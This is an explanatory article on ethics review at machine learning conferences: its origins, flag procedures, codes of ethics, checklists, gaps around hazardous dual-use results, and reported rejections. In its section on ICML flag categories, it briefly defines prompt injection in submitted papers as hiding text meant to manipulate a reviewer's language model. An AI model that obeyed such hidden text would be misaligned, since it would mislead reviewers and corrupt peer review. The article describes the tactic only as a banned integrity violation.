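# Ethics review at machine learning conferences

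## How machine learning conferences select papers and why they added ethics review

Ethics review at machine learning conferences is a second reading of some submitted papers that checks for possible harms rather than scientific quality. A member of the conference's committee who sees a problem ticks the "ethics flag" box on the review form. Volunteer ethics reviewers then read the paper and advise its authors and the committee, but they do not decide whether it is accepted. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) introduced the procedure in 2020. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the main conferences in computational linguistics have their own versions.

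### Why conferences and not journals

Machine learning researchers usually submit their finished studies to conferences, while researchers in most sciences submit theirs to journals. The conference publishes the full paper in its proceedings, and a paper at one of the large conferences counts toward jobs and promotions much as a good journal article does in other fields.

Conferences attract researchers in large part because they run on a fixed schedule. NeurIPS (2026) set a deadline of 6 May for full papers and scheduled decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. Journals in the field have no common deadline and take papers all year round. Researchers still publish in them, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 papers from three journals for presentation at the December conference. By comparison, the main track of the previous year's conference accepted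 5,290 papers.

Speed matters in machine learning because results can become outdated within months. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) treats anything that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous with a paper submitted in May, so that reviewers do not reject the submission for failing to improve on it. Because the conference calendar is fixed, all the papers arrive at once, and the organisers must find people to read them in the same few weeks.

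### One paper from submission to decision

To submit a paper to NeurIPS 2026, each author needed a profile on OpenReview, the website where these conferences run their reviewing and publish some or all of the reviews. The profile lists employers and recent co-authors, which helps the organisers avoid assigning the paper to the authors' friends and colleagues. Abstracts were due on 4 May and full papers on 6 May (NeurIPS, 2026). Papers could have at most nine pages of main text, had to omit the authors' names, and had to end with a completed checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact.

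The authors could also post the same paper under their own names as a preprint, a public version that appears before or during peer review, usually on the repository arXiv. NeurIPS does not penalize a submission for having a preprint. This complicates ethics review, because a paper may have been public for months before an ethics reviewer reads it.

Conference organisers desk-reject some papers, meaning they reject them without a full review. They usually do so because the authors broke a rule, for example by leaving their names in, exceeding the page limit or submitting the same work to two places. They can also desk-reject a paper to penalise conduct. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers that year, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer designated for each paper had used a language model after agreeing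 not to.

The surviving papers go to a committee with three main levels. Reviewers assess the papers and write reports. An area chair oversees a batch of papers, finding reviewers, judging the quality of their reports, leading the discussion and recommending a decision. Program chairs run the whole process and settle the hard cases. NeurIPS also has senior area chairs, between the area chairs and the program chairs. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track in 2025 had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs, 199 senior area chairs and a small team above them.

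Authors then see the reviews and may answer them. At NeurIPS in 2026, authors first drafted a reply to each review. Reviewers and area chairs then read the replies and could ask further questions, and finally the committee discussed the paper among themselves. Authors could not upload a revised paper during this time. If somebody had raised an ethics flag, the reviewers and area chair also took the ethics reviewers' comments into account, and the authors could respond to those comments too.

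Acceptance depends on more than a paper's average score. In 2025 some area chairs argued for papers that their reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often agreed. Other papers were rejected despite high scores because an area chair found a serious fault late. The main track accepted 24.52% of submissions. NeurIPS has run two experiments that show how much luck is involved, by having separate committees judge the same papers. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that in both experiments an independent rerun would have changed roughly half of the accepted list, although submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two. Ethics review also depends on the judgement of these reviewers and area chairs, because ethics reviewers see only the papers that one of them flags.

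After the decision, NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers. For rejected papers, these stay private unless their authors choose within two weeks to publish them.

### How fast submissions grew

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | | |
| 2021 | 9,122 | | |
| 2024 | 15,671 | | 7,262 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 12,107 | 11,603 |
| 2026 | roughly 23,500 (estimate) | 26,600 | 19,525 |

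The NeurIPS figures for 2024 and 2025 cover the main track only. In the year NeurIPS began ethics review, it received fewer than half as many papers as its main track did five years later. ICML submissions more than doubled in a single year. *Rejoinder* (2026), whose authors include organisers of ICML 2023, puts the number at 26,600 and calls that conference the largest in the field up to then. ICLR received about 490 submissions in 2017.

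The NeurIPS entry for 2026 is inferred from the number of reviews. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) puts that number at about 92,000 full reviews, or 184,000 hours of expert work at two hours each. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives figures of 76,139 reviews and 19,525 submissions for ICLR 2026, or about 3.9 reviews per paper. At the same rate, NeurIPS would have between 23,000 and 24,000 papers. A different number of reviews per paper would change the estimate by thousands.

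Submission totals also overstate how many papers a committee accepts or rejects after review. Only 13,763 of ICLR's 19,525 submissions reached that decision; authors withdrew the others or organisers desk-rejected them. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of those submitted and 39% of those decided. An ethics process may still have to deal with the larger number, since a paper can be flagged before it is withdrawn.

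The committee's headcount has only partly kept pace with submissions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) collects the rosters for 2024 and 2025. At NeurIPS, the number of reviewers rose by half, faster than submissions, but the number of area chairs rose by only about a fifth, so their average load grew from 11.2 papers to 13.0. Experienced members are harder to recruit than new ones. The 2025 program chairs said that they had taken on more self-nominated area chairs, many of them new to the role at NeurIPS, and that this kind of growth made reviewing noisier.

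Submissions to ICLR 2027 look set to grow to more than 60,000, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. In response, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 papers per author and placed a limit on authors who have never published at a major venue.

### The proposal of 2018

The Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger computer scientists under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's professional society, made the case for considering social consequences in peer review. The group first put forward *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) in March 2018. *It's Time to Do Something* addressed all of computing, not just machine learning, and argued that reviewers should require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative."

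Hecht and colleagues argued that computer scientists routinely justify their work by the good it will do and hardly ever mention the jobs it may remove or the privacy it may erode. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and left out the side effects. Because reviewers already help decide what gets published, a change in what they ask for would reach every author without any new institution, and a willing reviewer could begin with the next paper they reviewed. As a first test of which impacts were "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage and support their claims with citations.

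Hecht and colleagues proposed that if a paper would do more harm than good, its authors should first describe policies or further technologies that could reduce the harm. If the harm would still outweigh the good, the conference should publish the paper anyway, but the community should hold its authors accountable in hiring and promotion. They were stricter about grant proposals, arguing that taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. In *The ethics of computer science* that July, Gibney (2018) called the idea controversial and summarized it as a requirement to disclose harms or face rejection. Under the proposal, a paper on a dangerous method could therefore be published as long as it disclosed the harm.

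Hecht and colleagues answered four objections they expected. One was that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology. They replied that authors already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on drivers' jobs, were obvious years ahead. It is hard to defend predicting benefits while declining to predict harms, but this argument has less force for a theorem or a general training method, where the authors may have no particular use in mind.

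They answered the worry that authors and reviewers would disagree about what counts as a harm by arguing that, in most cases, authors need only list the impacts, without agreeing on a verdict. They admitted that some papers would be treated unfairly while standards were still forming, but thought this was acceptable, even if the papers were their own. They also expected authors to paste the same boilerplate into paper after paper, but held that this would still be better than saying nothing. This last reply is the weakest, because a paragraph that everyone knows to be empty may teach authors and reviewers to treat the whole exercise as a formality.

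In *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, Williams and Gilbert (2019) shared the aim of more ethical research but were sceptical that making researchers and reviewers consider consequences would achieve it.

Hecht and colleagues also noted that preprints bypass peer review. They suggested that technology journalists ask researchers about the downsides of their work, and some members of the group wanted journalists to stop covering preprints, though conferences cannot enforce either suggestion.

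### From impact statement to checklist

NeurIPS took up the idea in its 2020 call for papers, which required every paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. The stated reason was to give a balanced perspective. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers. The call also said that NeurIPS might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific merit, for example if it reinforced unfair bias or had a "primary purpose of harm or injury." This went beyond the 2018 proposal, because NeurIPS could now reject a paper for the content of its research as well as for failing to discuss its consequences.

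The rule quickly drew reactions. In a forum thread, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, one commenter welcomed it but pointed out that machine learning researchers have no training in analysing social consequences and that, without guidance, they would all think of wildly different things. Another expected some authors to write filler but still counted the rule as a small win, because it marked concern about safety as a normal part of a paper. A third just cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Another commenter was openly hostile and saw the rule as politics intruding on science. Jack Poulson, the founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw value even in getting people to think about these things, according to a December 2020 news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

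From the start, NeurIPS let researchers whose work was very theoretical write that a statement was not applicable (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*). About a tenth of the accepted papers included that response or something close to it.

The requirement lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs drew on a survey of authors, a workshop on broader impacts and the experience of other research communities, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in where and how they discussed it. They dropped the separate statement and introduced the paper checklist, a list of questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact that authors answer and submit with the paper. One question asked whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts. Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper, and this is still the case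 in 2026.

The complaint about missing guidance was fair. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that no earlier public document had told authors what the conference considered ethically relevant. In 2020 the organisers had shared guidelines with the ethics reviewers, and a committee of machine learning researchers, legal scholars and specialists in AI ethics developed these into a public version. The committee gave two reasons for having guidelines. Research affects people's lives when it is applied, so authors should describe its risks as well as its benefits. Researchers also have duties in how they conduct the research, such as explaining how they obtained data about people and whether those people consented. Bengio and colleagues expected disagreement about how serious a given problem was, and hoped that precedents would build up over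 time.

The checklist's guidance and flexibility addressed authors' complaints, but it did less about their incentive to understate harms, since they still want their papers accepted. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward candour about negative impacts and not to punish it, though an instruction can do little more to change that incentive.

### Review boards and misconduct inquiries

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that approves research on human subjects before it starts. It can require changes to a study or block it. Conference ethics review happens after the experiments are over and the paper is written, which is too late to protect the participants. But it covers more than IRB review, because ethics reviewers also consider how other people might use the results.

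A project that trains a system to guess people's sexuality from photographs already on the web may never go before a review board, depending on local rules, because the researchers don't deal with any participants. An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS would still have many concerns to raise. The conference's process does not replace a board's, however. NeurIPS requires authors whose research involves human participants to follow their own institution's procedure, or an equivalent informal one where none exists, and it obtains board approval for the experiments it runs on its own reviewing.

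Inquiries into plagiarism and collusion are separate from ethics review. Collusion here means that authors secretly arrange favourable reviews with committee members. The program chairs decide whether somebody cheated after hearing from the accused. Penalties can apply to people as well as papers. NeurIPS can reject everything an offender has under consideration and inform their employer. Ethics reviewers have no such powers, and they mostly advise on how to improve a paper or release its data more safely. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and NeurIPS reserves that for extreme cases. It can also investigate a breach of its code of ethics after publication and revoke the paper's status.

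## The written rules: codes of ethics, flags and paper checklists

NeurIPS and ICML publish their ethics rules, so outsiders can see who has the authority to stop a paper and what the organisers want reviewers to look for. Outsiders cannot tell from the rules how often reviewers use the flag, whether anybody reads the checklists, or how many papers the program chairs reject over ethics. Reviewers may be much more or less strict than the written code. The rules still affect what ethics review can achieve, because volunteers with a few weeks and a handful of papers each are unlikely to do much more than they are asked to do.

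### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The Code binds the conference's committees as well as its authors. ICML adapted its research ethics policy from the Code and refers readers to it for details, so the Code is the closest thing these conferences have to a common standard.

The first part makes fairly concrete demands about harm that researchers may do in the course of their work. Authors who hire crowdworkers must pay at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where the work takes place. They should keep personally identifiable information in datasets to a minimum unless the people concerned have consented, and explain why if they collect data about real people without asking them. They should also stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise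 them. A reviewer can check much of this against the paper, such as whether the authors report what they paid crowdworkers.

The second part covers the consequences of research for society under eight headings: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. Its language is softer than the first part's. On safety, NeurIPS wants authors to consider whether their technology could foreseeably "harm, injure or kill people through its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse." On security, they should consider whether applications could "open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents", and if so take concrete steps to recommend or build protections. Apart from those protections, this part mostly requires authors to think about dangers and write them down.

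NeurIPS refuses two kinds of work outright. It does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". The weapons rule depends on the authors' purpose, so it does not apply to a team that trains a general chemistry model, even if other people could use the model to design poisons. The rule on illegal activity looks much broader. Taken literally, it would cover any paper that explains how to break into a computer system. NeurIPS can hardly mean that, because elsewhere in the Code it tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's procedure for responsible disclosure. In computer security, this usually means telling the owner first and publishing after there has been time to fix the problem.

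The last part lists ways of reducing harm. Authors who release data or models should attach licences that state the intended use and limitations. They should protect sensitive data with measures such as encryption. Models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before getting access.

The Code's standing web page mentions only one sanction: NeurIPS may refuse to let authors present work that violates it. The 2026 handbook adds a list of penalties that includes removal from the reviewing system, loss of the paper's published status and sanctions at future conferences. It also includes informing the home institutions of the "colluding parties", although a breach of the Code need not involve collusion. The organisers seem to have copied the list from their rule against rigged reviews. It gives them a lot of power on paper, but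 it does not look like a scale of penalties designed for ethical failings.

### A flagged paper at NeurIPS, step by step

A NeurIPS reviewer comes to the ethics flag near the end of the review form. One option is that the paper raises no concerns, or only very minor ones. Another is for a clear and major concern on which the reviewer needs no advice. The remaining eight name the subjects on which a reviewer might want an expert:

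- improper treatment of people who took part in a study
- privacy, consent and copyright in the data
- poor or unrepresentative data
- safety and security
- unfair or discriminatory results
- use of the work to deceive or harass people
- damage to the environment
- human rights, including surveillance

NeurIPS sets a high bar for raising one of these flags. It tells reviewers that a request for ethics review means the paper has potential problems that would justify rejection if confirmed. It also asks them not to lower the score of a paper they flag, presumably so that the paper doesn't suffer for an unconfirmed suspicion. This bar fits poorly with the work of ethics reviewers, who mostly suggest improvements. A reviewer who took the form literally would not flag a paper with a real but fixable problem, where those suggestions would help most.

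The form also offers ethics review to reviewers who are unsure, for instance because they suspect a privacy problem and want a specialist's opinion. A reviewer who is certain of a violation should take it to the area chair and need not ask for an ethics review. NeurIPS's example is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal. Some of the plainest violations may therefore never reach an ethics reviewer or appear in a count of ethics reviews.

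Reviewers raise most flags during the initial reviewing, but they and the chairs can also raise one later, while discussing the paper. Area chairs must make sure that any questionable paper in their batch is flagged. Reviewers in the Evaluations & Datasets track, the second stream of submissions in 2026, flag papers the same way, according to that track's guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). Anyone who suspects a breach of the Code can also write to a NeurIPS hotline.

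Other conferences sort their flags differently. ICLR divides flagged papers between its chairs and an ethics committee. The computational linguistics conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require whoever flags a paper to justify the flag, and the ethics chairs assess that justification before they order a full ethics review.

NeurIPS (2026) called for volunteers to review papers flagged for ethics concerns. People could nominate themselves, and each was asked to review up to five papers. The main review period ran from July 6 to July 20, followed by an emergency period from July 22 to August 13, when a request could arrive on any day. Volunteers could sign up for either or both. The organisers warned them that ICML would take place from July 6 to July 11, so anyone attending it would lose much of the first week. The ethics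 chairs for 2026 were Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel. The call does not state how the chairs would match papers to reviewers' expertise or how many ethics reviewers each paper would get.

The 2024 guidelines describe the task in the most detail. NeurIPS told ethics reviewers to treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, and to "validate or disprove" it. It expected some flags to be mistaken. Ethics reviewers also had to look for concerns that the main reviewers had missed and judge whether the authors had done enough to reduce the risks. A paper did not need to remove a risk completely, and ethics reviewers could propose further measures. For example, if a reviewer had flagged a paper because criminals might use it to make deepfakes, the ethics reviewer would comment on how real that danger was and what the authors had done about it. NeurIPS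 also reminded ethics reviewers that submissions come from all over the world, and that a practice that offends people in one country may be unremarkable in another.

These questions do not cover whether the conference should publish the paper. An ethics reviewer can conclude that the danger is real and the mitigation poor, but the guidelines do not specify how serious these problems must be to make a paper unacceptable.

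The ethics review goes to the main reviewers, the area chair and the authors, without the ethics reviewer's name. NeurIPS does not label flagged papers publicly. If a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics review, but they have no such choice about the ordinary reviews. Outside researchers therefore see only the ethics reviews that authors chose to publish, and authors have a reason to keep harsh ones private.

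The main committee decides whether to accept a paper. In the call, NeurIPS describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers and stresses that ethics review is not punitive. In rare situations, the committee may reject a submission that has grossly violated the Code, taking the ethics reviewers' recommendations into account. According to the call, when this has happened, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit the paper to NeurIPS.

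NeurIPS has changed who makes this decision, or at least how it describes the decision. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) reserved such rejections for area chairs, while the 2026 handbook gives the power to the program chairs. The program chairs see the whole conference, so they can at least treat similar cases alike, which more than a thousand area chairs acting separately could not.

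Ethical concerns can also lead to a paper's rejection through its ordinary scores. NeurIPS reserves the two highest grades for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations" and lists unaddressed ethical considerations as one possible reason for the lowest grade. ICML (2026) uses nearly the same wording on its review form. A reviewer who objects to a paper's ethics can mark it down, and the area chair can recommend rejection without any ethics reviewer reading it. Such a paper would look like any other rejected paper in the records, so a count of formal rejections on ethical grounds is a lower limit on how often ethics affected a decision.

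### ICML's flag categories

ICML's procedure starts the same way. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem flags the paper, explains the concern in detail and ticks the kinds of expertise the ethics reviewer should have. ICML's *Research Ethics* defines six categories for these flags, with an example or a rule for each.

| Flag category | What ICML expects, or its examples |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | A paper on a hiring algorithm should acknowledge the risk of bias and ideally analyse it |
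| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | A paper on weapons should discuss the risks of that application |
| Responsible research practice | A study with human subjects should show that the authors followed their institution's approval procedure or were exempt |
| Privacy and security | Authors who use personally identifiable information should make reasonable efforts to keep individuals from being recognisable in the results |
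| Legal compliance | Authors whose dataset contains copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement |
| Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud, collusion rings, prompt injection |

The review form has a seventh box, "Other", which the policy does not explain.

ICML has a milder policy on weapons than NeurIPS. It asks authors to discuss the risks of such work thoughtfully and, where it fits the scope of the work, to recommend ways of reducing them. The policy has no equivalent of the NeurIPS refusal, though it refers readers to the NeurIPS Code.

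It also limits how far authors have to look ahead. They must make a reasonable effort to identify risks that come directly from their methods, data or proposed application, but they need not deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". Without this limit, every paper on a faster training algorithm would need the same paragraph on everything that people might one day train with it. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) similarly asks authors to discuss consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation".

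"Unforeseeable" and "speculative" uses differ. Nobody can blame authors for omitting a use that no one could have foreseen, but a use can be easy to foresee and still be speculative, in the sense that no one has yet done it. If a new method makes language models better at long technical tasks, its authors can easily guess that it may also help people break into computer networks, even if they have tested it only on ordinary programming. Under ICML's wording, they can call this use speculative and leave it out. The authors make that judgement first, and nobody questions it unless a reviewer notices the omission.

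The most specific prohibitions in ICML's policy come from the EU AI Act. The policy makes authors responsible for complying with the Act wherever it applies to them, and lists the practices that the Act has banned since February 2, 2025. These include systems that manipulate people deceptively, exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, score people on their social behaviour, or predict crimes from personality traits. The Act also bans face recognition databases built by scraping images from the internet, most systems that infer emotions at work or in education, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. With narrow exceptions, it bans the real-time collection of biometric data in public places for law enforcement.

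These bans concern what companies and authorities do to people with AI systems. ICML does not explain how a reviewer should apply them to a research paper, whose authors may never have put a system into use. ICML acknowledges that legal requirements differ between countries, and a reviewer who is unsure can ask for an ethics reviewer with legal expertise. The list does not cover weapons or cyberattacks, so a model that proposes new toxins would not match any entry, although a study that infers office workers' moods from their faces would.

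Reviewers can flag research integrity concerns from the same menu, but ICML sends these flags directly to the program chairs for a ruling, and no ethics reviewer reads them. ICML's 2024 policy had the same rule and gave plagiarism and collusion rings as examples. The 2026 version adds fraud and prompt injection, which means hiding text in a paper to manipulate a language model that a reviewer might be using. Reviewers can also report misconduct on a separate form, and the program chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigates these reports.

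ICML reviewers use the same part of the review form to report ethical concerns and suspected misconduct. A count of flags could therefore include papers suspected of plagiarism as well as papers about surveillance, unless the organisers separate the two.

### What authors commit to in the NeurIPS checklist

Every NeurIPS paper must include a checklist, whether or not the paper is flagged. NeurIPS (2026) puts the checklist's sixteen questions at the end of its paper template and desk-rejects papers that leave them out. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in one or two sentences. If they answer "Yes", they should also point to the part of the paper that supports it. "N/A" can mean that the question does not apply or that the information is not available.

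Three of the questions bear most directly on harm to society.

| Subject | "Yes" | "No" | "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | The research conforms to the Code "in every respect" | Special circumstances require a deviation, which the authors explain | The authors have not reviewed the Code |
| Broader impacts | The paper discusses both positive and negative impacts | The paper does not discuss them, and the authors explain why | The work has no impact on society, and the authors explain why |
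| Safeguards | The paper describes safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models | The paper describes none, and the authors give a justification | The paper poses no such risks |

The question on the code of ethics requires the strongest commitment. Authors who answer "Yes" declare that they have met every provision of a long document, including vague ones such as considering whether their research will harm the environment. Answering "N/A" amounts to admitting that they have not read the code. Nearly all authors have reason to answer "Yes", so a reviewer learns little from the answer alone.

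To answer the broader impacts question, authors only have to say whether their paper discusses those impacts. To help them decide what to include, NeurIPS distinguishes between harms that arise when a technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when it is misused. It also separates direct consequences from remote ones. A paper that improves the quality of generative models can reasonably mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but a paper on a general algorithm for training neural networks does not have to mention that it would let somebody train a deepfake model faster. ICML sets a similar limit on speculative risks, but NeurIPS includes an example to show where the limit is.

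NeurIPS suggests that authors who find negative impacts could discuss ways to reduce them, such as restricting access to a model, publishing defences along with attacks or monitoring for misuse. This discussion is optional, so authors can honestly answer "Yes" on the checklist even if their paper describes a serious danger and offers no remedy.

The safeguards question covers pretrained language models, image generators, scraped datasets and other releases with a high risk of misuse. Authors might require users to follow guidelines, restrict who can obtain the model or add safety filters. NeurIPS concedes that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for a good-faith effort. The question applies only to data and models, so if the dangerous part of a paper is a method that a competent reader could follow from the text, the authors can truthfully answer "N/A".

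NeurIPS tells authors that answering "No" is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and that neither "No" nor "N/A" is generally grounds for rejection. The template warns authors about their answers to only two questions. Reviewers will not think well of a "No" or "N/A" on whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions, or of a "No" on whether a paper with experiments gives enough information to reproduce them. The three questions above carry no such warning. A frank "No" on the code of ethics would still probably attract a reviewer's attention and might lead to a flag, which gives authors one more reason to avoid that answer.

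Checking the answers falls mostly to the ordinary reviewers. In the template, NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in the handbook it tells reviewers only to "feel free" to use it as a tool. Area chairs and senior area chairs can also see the answers, and ethics reviewers can see them for flagged papers only. NeurIPS does not assign anyone to verify each answer, although it has tried out an automated checklist assistant. The final checklist appears with each accepted paper, which gives authors some reason to be careful because readers can catch a false answer, though only after publication.

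### Results too dangerous to publish

The NeurIPS Code, the 2026 checklist and ICML's research ethics policy do not mention biological or chemical weapons. Cyber capabilities appear only indirectly, through the provisions on security vulnerabilities and responsible disclosure. These provisions were written for researchers who find a flaw in a particular system and can report it to the owner. They help little with a method that makes AI models better at finding flaws in any system, because there is no single owner to notify.

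NeurIPS has been more explicit in the past. In its 2023 guidelines for reviewers, it noted that machine learning methods for drug discovery had also proved applicable to designing biochemical weapons. TMLR's guidelines, which derive from the 2021 NeurIPS version, have no such line, so NeurIPS probably added it between 2021 and 2023. The 2024 instructions to ethics reviewers gave autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples under safety and security. On this subject, the Code itself only links, under further reading, to an article on the dual use of drug discovery (research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends). The 2026 call for ethics reviewers refers to ethics guidelines for reviewers, so some volunteers may still come across the older example, though it doesn't require them to check for anything.

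A reviewer worried about such a result could still flag it. At NeurIPS the natural box is "safety and security". The choice is less obvious at ICML, where the example under "privacy and security" is about personal data, so the reviewer might choose inappropriate applications or "Other".

Neither conference gives the reviewer or the ethics reviewer a procedure for what comes next. Their rules do not provide for publishing a paper without its most dangerous details, delaying it, limiting who can read it or consulting a government body. The closest guidance is the handbook's advice on a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. NeurIPS leaves it to the reader's discretion whether to ask the authors for a revision before publication or to reject the paper "with encouragement to submit to another conference". The handbook treats the omission like any other imperfection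 that authors might be able to fix. That is reasonable if the paper only lacks a paragraph of discussion. If the method itself is dangerous, the revised paper still contains it, with a warning added, and a rejected paper goes to another conference's reviewers. The authors may also have already posted the paper as a preprint.

The 2023 guidelines went a little further. When a paper's main contribution was inseparable from a questionable application, such as reconstructing a person's face from a recording of their speech, NeurIPS told readers to examine critically whether the scientific merits outweighed the potential harms. It also expected anyone publishing a new attack to supply defences, as is standard in computer security. A hazardous result raises the same question of merit against harm, but the guidelines gave no scale for comparing the two and did not mention who should have the relevant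 knowledge.

Confidentiality makes that knowledge harder to find. Reviewers may not share a submission with anyone outside the process unless they formally invite that person through OpenReview. This protects authors from theft and keeps dangerous manuscripts from spreading further. But a machine learning researcher who wonders whether a protein design method is hazardous cannot just show the paper to a biologist colleague.

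The rules on reproducibility, by contrast, favor disclosure. The Code requires every submission to include enough information for others to reproduce the results, and lists this among the measures for mitigating harm. This is fair for most research, since outsiders cannot audit results they cannot reproduce. But authors who withheld a crucial step because it was dangerous would have to defend a "No" on one of the two subjects where the template includes a warning about the reviewers' reaction. NeurIPS does accept "No" on the release of code, and it allows authors to limit access to a model to registered users as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. Again, this helps more with a model than with a written method.

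In 2023, NeurIPS told reviewers that much of the purpose of ethics review was education and disclosure, and that "Ethics should guide, not limit scientific discovery and advancement." The program chairs can still reject a hazardous paper, but they have not told reviewers which results would count as extreme cases. Such a paper therefore reaches the chairs only if a reviewer or area chair recognises the danger without guidance and refers it to them.

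## Outcomes reported by NeurIPS organisers

NeurIPS organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and the only evidence of how often they do so comes from the organisers themselves. They published the results of ethics review for 2020 and 2021, and some results for 2022. After that, they published only the numbers of flagged papers and ethics reviewers, and for 2025 only the number of ethics reviewers.

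| Year | Ethics reviewers | Flagged papers | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | no total; 13 had an ethics review | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 105 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 8 | 1, plus 1 in the datasets track partly on ethical grounds |
| 2022 | 128 | 500 of 10,858 (4.6%); 474 (4.4%) in a later count | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 396 | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | no figure | no figure |
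| 2024 | 377 | 958 of 17,491 (5.5%) | no figure | no figure |
| 2025 | 641 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The 2021 flag count covers only the main track. The 2022 to 2024 counts also include the Datasets and Benchmarks track, a separate stream for new datasets and tests of models, where flags are much more common.

### Four rejections in 2020

In the first year, very few papers reached an ethics reviewer. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) told reviewers to answer yes or no to a question about ethical concerns, and a paper went to an ethics reviewer only if the area chair agreed with the concern. The paper also needed strong technical reviews, presumably because the committee would reject papers without them anyway.

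Thirteen papers met these conditions. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' account at length. The organisers rejected four of the papers on ethical grounds, after a discussion that included the original reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs. They accepted seven more conditionally. Some authors had to rewrite their broader impact statement to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly, while others had to change the research itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset. An area chair would then check the final version. The organisers did not mention the other two papers, which they probably accepted without conditions. They wrote too early to report whether all seven sets of authors made the promised changes.

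They also did not explain why they rejected the four papers. The blogger could imagine good reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data, but warned that a committee might also reject papers because it disliked their findings or research questions. Without the reasons, readers can learn less from these rejections, the most that NeurIPS has reported on ethical grounds. If the papers were rejected for misusing people's data, for example, readers could infer little about how the committee would handle a sound paper on a dangerous method.

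Researchers have since disagreed about whether the committee had this power in 2020. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020 but could in 2021. They cited the post in which NeurIPS (2021) introduced the paper checklist. The program chairs wrote in that post that they might reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases, but they also wrote that ethics reviews would "continue" and did not present the power to reject as new.

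The evidence from 2020 contradicts Liu and colleagues. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the call for papers, which already allowed rejection on ethical grounds. All 13 papers had strong technical reviews, so it is hard to see why else the four would have been rejected. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reported the rejections in the week of the conference.

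Ethics reviewers may have had less power in 2021 than in 2020. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman, that year's communications chair, said that final acceptance of a flagged paper also depended on a positive assessment by the ethics reviewers. If he described the procedure accurately, ethics reviewers had something close to a veto in 2020. The 2021 program chairs wrote that ethics reviewers had no authority to reject papers.

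### Ethics reviews for every flagged paper in 2021

The organisers changed the purpose of ethics review in its second year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that they assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, even those likely to be rejected on technical grounds, because they thought all authors could use the advice, including those who would have to submit elsewhere. Reviewing only the likely acceptances would have saved work, but it would also have turned the process into a filter for unethical content. The chairs described ethics reviews at this early stage as "educational, not prohibitive" and said they wanted to prompt reflection, not police submissions.

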